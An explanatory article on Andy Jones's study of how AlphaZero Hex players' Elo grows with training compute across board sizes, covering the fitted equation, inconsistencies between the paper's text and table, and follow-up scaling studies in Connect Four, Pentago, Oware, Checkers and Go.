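# Andy Jones's "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games": Elo as a Function of Compute

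## What was known by early 2021: scaling laws, AlphaZero, Hex and Elo

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the independent researcher Andy Jones measured how well small neural networks learn the board game Hex as the amount of computation used to train them grows. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. Playing strength, measured by Elo, the rating system used in chess, rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, until it reached perfect play. Results on the small boards predicted results on the larger ones. A side experiment showed that extra compute in training could replace compute during play. People have since cited this trade-off in arguments about language models, which can also use more compute either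 in training or on each answer.

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is used once, to produce a network, while test-time compute, also called inference compute, is used each time the network is used afterwards.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that gives a model's performance as a function of its size, training data or compute. Most are power laws, in which the result is proportional to x^α, so multiplying x by ten always multiplies the result by the same factor. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope α.

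The best-known scaling laws in early 2021 were for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the network design behind modern language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. They measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss fell as a power of each quantity, with exponents of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.89. But some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, had little effect.

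The compute law gives the loss when the model size is right for the compute budget and training stops well before the model has finished improving. These conditions matter for Hex too. If a single small network is trained for longer and longer, its loss ends up higher than the law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, although they had seen no sign of this yet.

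Scaling laws appealed to Jones partly for economic reasons. The largest experiments had become too expensive for all but a few institutions, and a scaling law lets a researcher train a series of cheap models and extrapolate to the expensive one. But the published laws covered only images and language, and in each case researchers had enlarged the model while keeping the problem fixed. With English text, there is no obvious way to vary the size of the problem. Jones wanted a task with adjustable difficulty, to find out whether results on easy versions predict results on hard ones.

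### How AlphaZero trains a network

DeepMind first built AlphaZero's method for Go, then extended it to chess and shogi. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the Go version, AlphaGo Zero. Training starts with the rules of the game and a network with random weights, and uses no human examples.

The network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and a number v that estimates who will win. A program could play using the network alone, by choosing the move with the highest probability.

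Before choosing a move, the program runs a tree search, using the network to guide how it looks ahead through possible moves. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the branches explored so far, taking the move with the highest value of Q + U at every step. Q is the average evaluation of the positions already reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to the network's probability for the move, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates as likely and later concentrates on those with high average evaluations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, while Jones's far smaller Hex programs used a tree of 64 positions.

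When the search ends, the program counts its visits to each available move and turns the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. In a hypothetical example, the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but every reply the search examines loses for the opponent. The move might then collect 40 of 64 visits, giving it a probability of about 62% in π.

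The program plays whole games against itself in this way and stores π for every position, along with the eventual winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large weights. So the network learns to produce immediately what previously required a search. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

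Such a program therefore uses search at two stages, first to generate its training data and later to play matches. The two searches can differ in size, which makes it possible to trade training compute against test-time compute.

### Hex

In Hex, which Piet Hein invented in 1942, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides, and the first to join their two sides with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Stones never move or leave the board. Draws are impossible because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player.

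Changing the size of a Hex board changes the difficulty without changing the rules. Going from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 board raises the number of cells from 9 to 81. Chess, Go and shogi have all accumulated minor rules, such as castling in chess, that complicate a program and cause bugs. Hex's simpler rules helped Jones write both the game and the tree search to run entirely on a graphics processor (GPU), with about 32,000 boards in play at once. Hex is still a deep game, and by Jones's account computers overtook people on large boards only in 2020.

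The third attraction of Hex was an existing program, MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so it never gives away a won position. Few games that are interesting to learn have such a reference player. Jones could use MoHex to compare every network with perfect play, and he made 9×9 the largest board in the study for that reason.

The player who moves first in Hex can always win with perfect play, so people usually add the "pie rule", in which one player makes the opening move and the other then decides whether to swap sides. Jones left this rule out and had the programs play in pairs of games, with each program moving first once. Two perfect players would then win one game each, for an even score.

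### From game results to Elo

A language model has a loss that anyone can compute from a text. A Hex player has only its results, and those depend on the opponent. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each player i a positive number γᵢ, its playing strength, and setting the expected score of i against j at

Eᵢ = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player with twice the strength of its opponent should score 2/3. Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, r = 400·log₁₀(γ), or equivalently γ = 10^(r/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γᵢ and substituting gives the usual Elo formula:

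Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + γⱼ/γᵢ) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

For a player with a 120-point lead, the exponent is −120/400 = −0.3. Since 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly ½, the expected score is 1/1.5, or about 2/3. A player with a 120-point lead is therefore twice as strong as the opponent, and one with a 400-point lead is ten times as strong, with an expected score of 10/11.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, spelled out what this means for scaling. Suppose that ratings rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute C, so that r = c·log₁₀(C) + b. Putting this into γ = 10^(r/400) gives

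γ = 10^(b/400) · C^(c/400)

Strength is then proportional to compute raised to the power α = c/400. The constant b multiplies every player's strength by the same amount, so it cancels out of every prediction. With a slope of 400 Elo per tenfold compute, α is 1, strength is proportional to compute, and a player with twice its opponent's compute should score 2/3. Neumann and Gros remark that scaling laws in games had at times gone unnoticed because a power law looks like a logarithm on an Elo axis. An exponent near 1 for playing strength can't be compared directly with the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss, because the two exponents describe different quantities.

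Expected scores depend only on the differences between Elo ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating doesn't change them. A rating list therefore needs a fixed reference point. Jones set perfect play by MoHex at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

A more serious limitation is that rating each player with one number assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always throws rock, another paper and a third scissors, each wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three average 50% and receive the same rating. The ratings then predict an even score in every pairing, although the same player always wins. Without transitivity, ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. If a second scissors player joins, rock's rating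 goes up, though rock plays exactly as before.

This worried Jones, because the pools for different board sizes held different numbers of players. As a check, Jones rated every player again from 64,000 games against a single top-rated opponent. The resulting curves were noisier but had the same form, and the fitted slope was 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 510 from the full pool. This is good evidence for a straight line, but weaker evidence for its exact slope. The check was also of little use for the weakest players. Random and perfect play on the 9×9 board are about 2,000 Elo apart, so a random player would win about one game in 100,000 (Jones writes one in a million, but each 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten, and 2,000 points is only five such factors). A random player would therefore win none of 64,000 games about half the time.

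### Chess and Go before 2021

Experiments on rating and computation go back to the early 1980s, when Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths. Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) collected the results. In the first experiment, published in 1982, Belle gained an average of 246 rating points for each extra ply (one move by one side) between depths of 3 and 8. In a second, published with Joe Condon in 1983, every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other, and the gain was 217 points per ply. If each ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, as chess programmers of the time assumed, a constant gain per ply means that rating rises linearly with the log of compute, and 246 points per ply is 100 points per doubling of compute.

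But each match lasted only 20 games. A 15–5 result suggests a lead of about 190 points, but under the error formula Heinz uses, it is compatible with anything from roughly 40 to 480. Heinz concluded that none of the chess self-play experiments published by then had enough games to measure the differences reliably. These included a 1994 experiment that varied speed directly, in which the program Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling over nine doublings with no sign of levelling off.

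Heinz then ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, and found diminishing returns from deeper search with 95% confidence. In Haworth's (2002) table of the results, the sixth ply added 159 points and the twelfth added 84. As depth increased, the deeper-searching version won less often and drew more often, while its losses stayed roughly steady. Some of this decline may be specific to chess, where a weaker player can hold a stronger one to a draw, since Hex has no draws. But the gains must eventually shrink in any game that can be played perfectly.

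Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to AlphaGo Zero, whose network had learned Go by itself. In a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move, the fully trained program reached a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. This was almost level with the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which used search, ran on 176 GPUs and was rated 3,144. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But these two ratings, for one network at the end of its training, don't show how rating grows with search in between, or how much more training the network would have needed to match the full program without search.

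## April 2021: how Elo rose with training compute in Hex

Survival & Flourishing, a funder concerned with humanity's long-term future, paid for Jones's work. Jones later joined the AI company Anthropic. The whole study ran on consumer hardware. Training took about 500 GPU-hours on rented RTX 2080 Ti cards, and rating the trained networks took about 100 more on two cards Jones owned.

### Making AlphaZero cheap

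Using small networks reduced the compute needed more than any other choice. ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, has about 20 million parameters and needs about 2 billion operations to evaluate one position. Jones found that two layers of 512 neurons were enough for perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board. That network has about 500,000 parameters and needs about 500,000 operations per position, roughly 4,000 times fewer than OpenGo. It has only 40 times fewer parameters, and the rest of the difference arises because OpenGo's convolutional network applies the same weights at every point on the board, while Jones's fully connected network uses each weight once.

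AlphaZero programs usually run the game's rules and the tree search on a CPU. Speeding those up helps little when the network is large, because evaluating positions takes nearly all of the running time. But they become the slow parts when the network is this small, so it was worth moving everything onto the GPU.

Jones also changed the search. In the standard version, if the search finds a very good move late, it needs many more simulations before the visit counts reflect the move's value. Jones adapted a published method that instead calculates the new move probabilities by solving a small optimisation problem at each position, so a tree of 64 positions was large enough. Each training step used about 32,000 positions, compared with about 1,000 in other implementations, and the program learned only from the latest 2 million positions. The fastest 9×9 run came within 50 Elo of perfect play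 in a little under three hours on one card.

Jones later found a bug in the constant this search uses to balance the network's own move probabilities against what the search has found. Jones warned that the bug had probably affected the paper's results, but left it in the public code so that the code would still reproduce them. A corrected program might learn faster or slower than the one the paper measured.

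### Networks, snapshots and matches

Jones varied training compute by changing the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer, and the length of the run. Layer and neuron counts went up in powers of two, from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones used preliminary runs to set upper limits for each board size. On 3×3, the limits were four layers of two neurons and 10¹² FLOP of training, while on 9×9 they were eight layers of 1,024 neurons and 10¹⁷ FLOP. Jones trained about 200 networks across seven board sizes, or roughly 30 per board.

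During each run the program saved snapshots, copies of the partly trained network that Jones then rated as separate players. The snapshots were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute. A run that reached its compute limit produced 21 of them, and the whole study produced 2,800. On each board size, every snapshot played every other snapshot 1,024 times, half with each colour, for about 700 million games in total. All players used the same 64-position search as in training.

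These games determine only the differences between ratings. To place zero, the rating of perfect play, Jones had the best networks play 128 games against MoHex, and they won about half. Without the pie rule, a perfect player wins every game in which it moves first, so no opponent can average more than half against it or be rated above zero.

### The fitted equation

Each training run's Elo forms a rough S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The network starts at random play, improves, and levels off, and the smaller networks level off well short of perfect play. Jones took the highest Elo any snapshot reached at each level of compute and called the resulting curve the compute frontier. It resembles the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, which also assumes the best model size for each compute budget.

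For a board of size n and training compute C in FLOP, the sloping part of the frontier is

Elo = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·n − 4400

The equation applies only between a floor of 570 − 270·n, which represents random play, and a ceiling of 0. With less compute the rating stays at the floor, and with more it stays at 0. Jones also tried straight lines, which fitted badly because the real curves bend at both ends, and smooth S-curves, which fitted as well as this equation but had parameters that were harder to interpret.

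On the 9×9 board the floor is 570 − 2,430 = −1,860 Elo. Perfect play requires 510·log₁₀(C) = 430·9 + 4,400 = 8,270, so log₁₀(C) is 16.2 and C is about 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP. The same calculation for the floor shows the rating starting to rise at about 3.7×10¹² FLOP. In between, a network trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP should have a rating of −620, which means an average score of about 3% against perfect play. Here are the results for four of the boards:

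| Board | Random play (Elo) | Compute where Elo starts to rise (FLOP) | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 4.9×10¹⁰ | 1.4×10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2.1×10¹¹ | 7.0×10¹² |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 8.7×10¹¹ | 3.4×10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7×10¹² | 1.6×10¹⁶ |

The last column slightly underestimates the compute needed. It marks where a straight line meets zero, but the real curves flatten as they approach zero, so the last few Elo points take more compute than the equation implies.

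Solving the equation for compute gives

log₁₀(C) = (Elo + 430·n + 4400) / 510

Adding one to n raises log₁₀(C) by 430/510 = 0.843, and 10^0.843 is 7.0. Each step up in board size therefore multiplies the compute needed for perfect play, or for any other fixed rating on the slope, by seven. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by about 115,000. The number of possible board arrangements grows far faster. A 9×9 board has 17 more cells than an 8×8 board, and each cell can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, so there are 3¹⁷, or about 130 million, times as many arrangements.

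*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the Hex result as Elo rising with log compute, with the same coefficient for every board size. Jones's equation uses a single slope for all seven boards, so it assumes that the coefficient is constant. The evidence for this assumption is that the equation fits well.

The frontier records only the best runs. With about 30 networks per board, the highest rating at a given compute depends partly on which sizes Jones trained and partly on luck, since taking the maximum favours lucky runs. A typical run falls below the frontier, though a better design than this family of networks might exceed it. This affects the curve's position more than its slope, unless the luck or the tuning varies with compute.

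### Forecasting larger boards

To test whether the equation could predict results as well as describe them, Jones fitted it to only those of the seven boards up to a given size and compared its forecasts with the frontiers of the larger ones. A fit to sizes 3 to 6, for example, gives forecasts for sizes 7, 8 and 9.

The forecasts were good, and their error fell roughly exponentially with each board added to the fit. Jones plotted the error as residual variance, on a scale from 0.3 down to 0.003. The paper doesn't define the units, but these are presumably fractions of the total variance, since squared errors in Elo would be far larger. If so, 0.3 means that the forecast leaves 30% of the variation in ratings unexplained, and 0.003 means 0.3%.

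This result gives the paper its title, since the small experiments used an easier problem as well as smaller networks. By the fitted equation, perfect play on 6×6 takes about 5×10¹³ FLOP, a third of one percent of what 9×9 requires. But the boards all share one set of rules and one kind of network, so forecasting from small boards to larger ones is much easier than forecasting from Hex to another game would be. The test also covers at most five board sizes beyond the two smallest.

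### Figures in the text that don't match the table

Jones published the fitted parameters in a table and summarised them in the text. The text's figure of a sevenfold rise in compute for perfect play matches the table, and so does its slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, rounded from 510, but two other figures don't.

The distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo with each step up in board size according to the text, but by 270 according to the table. The table must be more accurate, because six steps of 500 would add 3,000 Elo between 3×3 and 9×9, and Jones elsewhere puts the entire distance on 9×9 at about 2,000.

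According to the text, the compute needed for any improvement over random play also quadruples with each step up in board size, but the table implies that it only doubles. Each step lowers the sloping line by 430 Elo and the floor by 270, so the line must rise another 160 Elo to reach the floor, which takes 10^(160/510), or about 2.1, times as much compute. Rounding in the table can't explain the discrepancy, since the largest shifts it allows in the parameters still give a factor between 1.9 and 2.2. The figures in the text are also inconsistent with each other. If compute for perfect play rises sevenfold and compute for the first improvement rises fourfold, the sloping section covers 7/4 times as much compute with each step, which adds about 120 Elo at 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute.

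The revised version of 15 April 2021 still has both sets of figures, and there seems to be no published correction. The bug in the search doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it would change the measurements that both the text and the table summarise. The table is the better source for these two quantities.

### Twice the compute and the random-numbers model

Jones summarized the slope by saying that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the games. On the standard Elo scale, the fitted slope means that doubling compute adds 510·log₁₀(2) = 154 points, for a slightly higher expected score of 71%. A score of 2/3 takes about 1.7 times the opponent's compute.

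The round figure interested Jones because the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out a very simple game with the same property. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, all from the same distribution, and the player holding the highest number wins. Suppose one player draws n numbers and the other m. The highest of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player holds it with probability

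n / (n + m)

If n is twice m, this is 2m/3m, or exactly 2/3. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, as long as there are no ties. The formula is also the Bradley–Terry model, with the number of draws as playing strength.

Jones suggested that Hex might work like the random-numbers game, with each network holding a pool of strategies proportional to its compute and the better strategy winning. Jones called the match serendipity on the evidence so far, and the fitted slope is another reason for caution. Strength is proportional to compute in the random-numbers game, but under the conversion that Neumann and Gros use, a slope of 510 Elo per tenfold compute makes strength proportional to compute to the power 1.3. The difference is small when one player has twice the compute of the other, but it grows with the ratio. With 100 times the compute, the stronger player would lose one game in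 101 in the random-numbers game and about one in 360 by the fitted slope. The random-numbers game also has no equivalent of perfect play, since a higher number is always possible, so it could describe only the sloping part of the frontier.

Jacob Hilton, whom Jones had thanked for advice, later applied the model outside board games. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he used it on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks of different lengths. Hilton treated a long task as many subtasks of random difficulty, the hardest of which decides the outcome. An AI model succeeds if its highest random draw beats the task's highest. If the task's number of draws is proportional to its length, the odds of success should be inversely proportional to length, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. His estimates of this exponent for 14 language models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13,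 and noise in the measured task lengths would tend to pull them below 1.

In a reply to Hilton's post, the philosopher Toby Ord described an even simpler model, in which each player puts tickets into a hat in proportion to its strength and someone draws the winning ticket. A player with twice the strength again wins 2/3 of the time, but the model involves no comparison of strategies. So even a win rate of exactly 2/3 wouldn't be enough to conclude that Hex networks draw on pools of strategies, because any process in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of compute would produce the same rate.

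### Ratings from a single opponent

When Jones checked for non-transitivity by rating every snapshot against one top player, so that the rest of the pool no longer mattered, the curves kept their form but became steeper. Refitting changed the other parameters too, and with them some of the derived quantities:

| | Every player against every other | Every player against one top player |
|---|---|---|
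| Elo per tenfold compute | 510 | 600 |
| Expected score with twice the compute | 71% | 74% |
| Random play on 9×9 (Elo) | −1,860 | −2,150 |
| Perfect play on 9×9 (FLOP) | 1.6×10¹⁶ | 4.8×10¹⁶ |
| Rise in compute for perfect play per board size | 7.0 times | 9.6 times |

Jones concluded that non-transitivity did not cause the frontiers, and their overall shape is similar under both methods. The fitted numbers differ, however, whereas they would agree apart from noise if the Bradley–Terry model described these players perfectly. The difference might come from noise in the weakest players' ratings, or from the model failing when players are very unequal, and the two fits alone aren't enough to tell which.

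The uncertainty grows when the equation is extrapolated beyond the boards in the study. For 11×11, a common size for games between people, the first fit predicts perfect play at about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP and the second at about 4.5×10¹⁸, more than five times as much. Nobody could check either forecast the way Jones checked the smaller boards, because MoHex doesn't play perfectly above 9×9.

### No sudden jumps

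Elo ratings changed steadily with both compute and board size. Before the experiments, Jones didn't know whether they would. A sudden jump at some level of compute might have meant that the networks had learned a key idea about the game, and a jump at some board size might have marked the smallest board on which such an idea could be learned.

Smooth ratings don't rule out sudden learning of particular skills. Elo summarises the results of whole games, so a network could learn to recognise one winning pattern all at once and gain only a few points if the pattern seldom decides a game. Forecasting does require the rating itself to be smooth, though, because a jump on 8×8 would have made any prediction from smaller boards wrong. Jones thought the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, and hoped to see the same measurements in other games.

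## 2022 to 2026: tests of the Elo law in other games

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros of Goethe University Frankfurt ran the first close test outside Hex, published in 2022 and revised in 2023. They trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four, so a turn offers at most 7 moves, and a game lasts about 25. In Pentago, players put marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate one quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. A turn offers up to 288 moves, but games last only about 17. Connect Four has a perfect solver and Pentago has a nearly perfect one, so perfect play could again mark the top of the Elo scale.

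### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros kept the depth of their networks fixed and varied the width of the hidden layers from 4 to 256 neurons. They repeated every training run with six random seeds and rated 1,326 players for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. All players used 300 search simulations per move, in training and in matches. They took almost every other setting unchanged from the example code in OpenSpiel, a public library of games and learning programs.

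They counted training compute as

C = S · T · F · D

where S is the number of training steps, T the simulations per move, F the cost of evaluating one position with the network, and D the number of new positions the program generates before each step. This covers self-play but not the adjustment of the network's weights, which is cheap by comparison. The program stored 65,536 positions and kept each for ten steps, so a step needed about 6,550 new ones. At 300 evaluations each, that is nearly 2 million evaluations, while the step itself adjusted the weights using only 1,024 positions. The omitted share is about the same for every network, so leaving it out hardly affects the slope.

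In both games the compute frontier rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it came close to perfect play. The compute exponent was 0.55 in both, while Neumann and Gros worked out about 1.3 from Jones's Hex results. Here is what the exponents mean in play, with the random-numbers model for comparison:

| | Compute exponent | Elo per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Expected score with ten times the compute | Compute needed to score 2/3 |
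|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 71% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| Random-numbers model | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% | 2 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% | 3.5 times |

The line was also straight in two new games, but less than half as steep. The new exponents are evidence against the random-numbers model, which requires an exponent of exactly 1. The model could fit any slope if the number of random numbers each player draws were proportional to some other power of its compute, but it would then no longer explain the slope's value.

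The straight lines probably aren't due to luck, since the exponents changed only slightly when Neumann and Gros redrew the frontier from the average of the six seeds. They also checked their ratings against outside players. The weakest Connect Four networks were almost 1,200 Elo below the solver, and some never won a game against it, so those games couldn't be used to rate them. Neumann and Gros instead built a series of solvers ranging from perfect to random play, and rated the networks using only games that involved these solvers. Elo rose with network size at almost the same rate as before. Jones's similar check on Hex, with a single opponent, had raised the slope from 510 to 600.

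Neumann and Gros say the reason for the gap between 0.55 and 1.3 is unclear. They suggest that it might come from differences between the games or between the networks, since Jones varied network depth as well as width. But the two studies also used different search sizes and training settings, and Neumann and Gros warn that tuning could change their exponents. Training Hex players with their code, or Connect Four players with Jones's, would help separate these explanations. The agreement between Connect Four and Pentago is weaker evidence for a shared exponent than it looks, because both experiments used the same code and nearly the same settings.

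### The best size for a network

Neumann and Gros also measured how playing strength depends on network size when compute is plentiful and only size limits performance. They trained every network for 10,000 steps and found that playing strength was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent therefore has an expected score of about 65%.

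Together, the two laws give the best network size for a compute budget. Along the frontier, strength is proportional to C^0.55. If each network on the frontier is the same number of Elo points short of its own final rating, its strength is also proportional to N^0.88. Setting the two equal gives

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.62

For Pentago the same ratio is 0.63. Neumann and Gros fitted only the height of the line, and the sizes of the networks on the frontier closely followed the predicted slope. With ten times the compute, the best network has about 4.2 times as many parameters. Each evaluation then takes roughly 4.2 times as much compute, which leaves enough for about 2.4 times as many training steps.

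Training should also stop early. Networks kept improving long after a larger network would have made better use of the same compute. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero appear to have trained for much longer than this. When Neumann and Gros extended their line to the compute these programs used, both networks fell far below it, and a network up to 100 times larger might have reached a higher Elo in the same training time. This is a long extrapolation, from small fully connected networks playing Connect Four to large convolutional ones playing Go and chess. DeepMind also had a good reason to prefer smaller networks, which are quicker to evaluate during a timed match.

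### Zipf's law and the order of learning

Playing strength followed a power law in these games, but loss, which is what scaling laws describe in language models, did not. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks on positions from random games, using the solver to get the correct answers. As the networks grew, the loss for predicting the winner fell and then rose again. The loss for choosing moves fell, but stayed far above its minimum. This may be partly because random play produces many positions that good players never reach.

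Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses positions from the programs' own games. Larger networks did predict the winner better on these positions. The paper also suggests that the power laws may stem from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n^a. For words in a language, a is close to 1. Positions in Connect Four and Pentago games followed the same law, with a between about 0.8 and 1.0.

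The game's branching is enough to make a position's frequency roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Suppose every turn offers seven moves, players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. Each of the 7 positions after one move then occurs in one game out of 7, each of the 49 positions after two moves in one out of 49, and so on. Frequency therefore falls in steps as rank increases, and real rules and skilled play smooth these steps into a line.

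Neumann and Gros link this to a theory that Michaud and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023. In that theory, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and each skill uses a fixed amount of its capacity. A network twice as large learns twice as many skills, but the additional ones are rarer, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the previous one. If the frequencies of the skills follow Zipf's law with an exponent a above 1, the remaining loss follows a power law in the network's size N, proportional to N^−(a−1).

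The Connect Four networks did learn common positions best, even though these come early in the game and take the solver far longer to work out than the rare ones near the end. Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the programs chose moves in matches. Over a range in which the programs remained just as likely to pick a best move, the frequencies of positions and the exponent for network size changed together. They take this as evidence of cause and effect. But with the least randomness, the same few games made up 75 to 90% of all positions, so it is hard to tell which part of the frequency curve mattered.

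The theory doesn't yet predict an Elo exponent. The measured values of a are between 0.8 and 1.0, so a − 1 is zero or negative, which would mean no improvement with size. Positions are only a stand-in for skills, since a network can apply one idea in many positions, and nobody has a list of the skills an AlphaZero network learns. Neumann and Gros say that a full account connecting frequencies to Elo is still missing.

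### Oware and Checkers, where larger networks play worse

The same paper reports that the pattern fails in Checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds on a board with twelve pits. In both games, Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with other settings got higher ratings, so the networks had not simply reached perfect play.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* traces the problem to captures. In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, so the number of possible positions keeps growing. In Oware and Checkers, captures remove pieces, and many games finish in the same few endings. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings in Checkers and 1,728 ways to place three seeds in Oware. This makes these endings some of the most common positions in training. In Oware, openings fill the first 163 places in the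 frequency ranking, but more than 80% of the positions after that come from late in the game.

A network gains little by learning these endings, because even an unguided search can solve them. The larger Oware networks still predicted them better than the smaller networks, but predicted the openings worse. During training, the largest network improved on openings and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that this is because the correct answer for an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of an ending is already settled. A large network might fit the many fixed endings and then be unable to relearn the openings without forgetting some of the endings.

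This explanation is tentative, because removing all the late positions from the training data did not solve the problem and the evidence from Checkers is less clear. In their first paper, Neumann and Gros had instead suspected the way their program presents an Oware board to the network, as 14 whole numbers rather than a grid of zeros and ones. They had seen large networks fail in a toy problem with similar input, but the failures stopped when they restored a rule from AlphaGo Zero that lets a new network generate training games only after it has beaten the current one. The training program may therefore be partly at fault, and a better one might restore the trend.

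Either way, using AlphaZero does not guarantee smooth scaling. A forecast from the smaller Oware networks would have wrongly placed the largest ones at the top of the ratings. The compute frontier did not reveal the problem, because the large networks that failed never reached it. It rose in a straight line in Oware too, with an exponent of 0.37, or about 150 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, though this exponent is uncertain because the networks had not finished improving. The games with clean results, Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, all start from an empty board and never remove a piece. According to the paper, Go and chess should also avoid this particular problem because their games usually end with many different positions still possible, but this is an untested prediction.

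### Go in 2026

Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, returned to Go in 2026 with about $10,000 of donated computing. The AI model Claude runs many of the experiments in his public codebase, *AutoGo*. Jang wrote there that preliminary experiments suggest Go networks scale with both training compute and test-time compute. The codebase's description gives no exponent or other figures, so the finding can't yet be compared with the results for Hex or Connect Four.

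Eric Jang was more cautious in a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Jang had set out to build a strong Go program by relying on scaling laws instead of specialised tricks, but said, "I have not been successful so far." Errors in the search had spoiled some of the early training data, so the first scaling curves were based on bad data. Jang advised getting a program to work well before measuring how it scales, and suggested repeating Jones's comparison of board sizes in Go, which people can play on a board of any size.

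*Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026), one of the project's run reports, compares four networks, with 8 million to 964 million parameters, trained on the same 6.6 million Go positions. All four reached almost the same lowest loss, although the largest used 67 times as much compute as the smallest to reach it. The larger networks then began to memorise the data, and their loss on new positions rose. These results provide little evidence about Jones's law, because an AlphaZero program keeps generating new games and the report measures loss instead of Elo.

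### High ratings and actual results

The strongest program Jang trained won 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, a lead of about 210 Elo points. But Jang had trained it specifically to beat KataGo, so it might do worse against other programs of the same strength.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had already shown how large this effect can be in their 2023 paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and these won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. That score would normally imply a lead of about 600 Elo, yet a human amateur could beat the same opponents, which win by luring KataGo into blunders and otherwise play poorly. Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent this rock-paper-scissors pattern. The Hex, Connect Four and Pentago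 pools contained no players trained to exploit another, so their straight lines show how strength grows among programs that all learned in the same way, not how hard they are to exploit.

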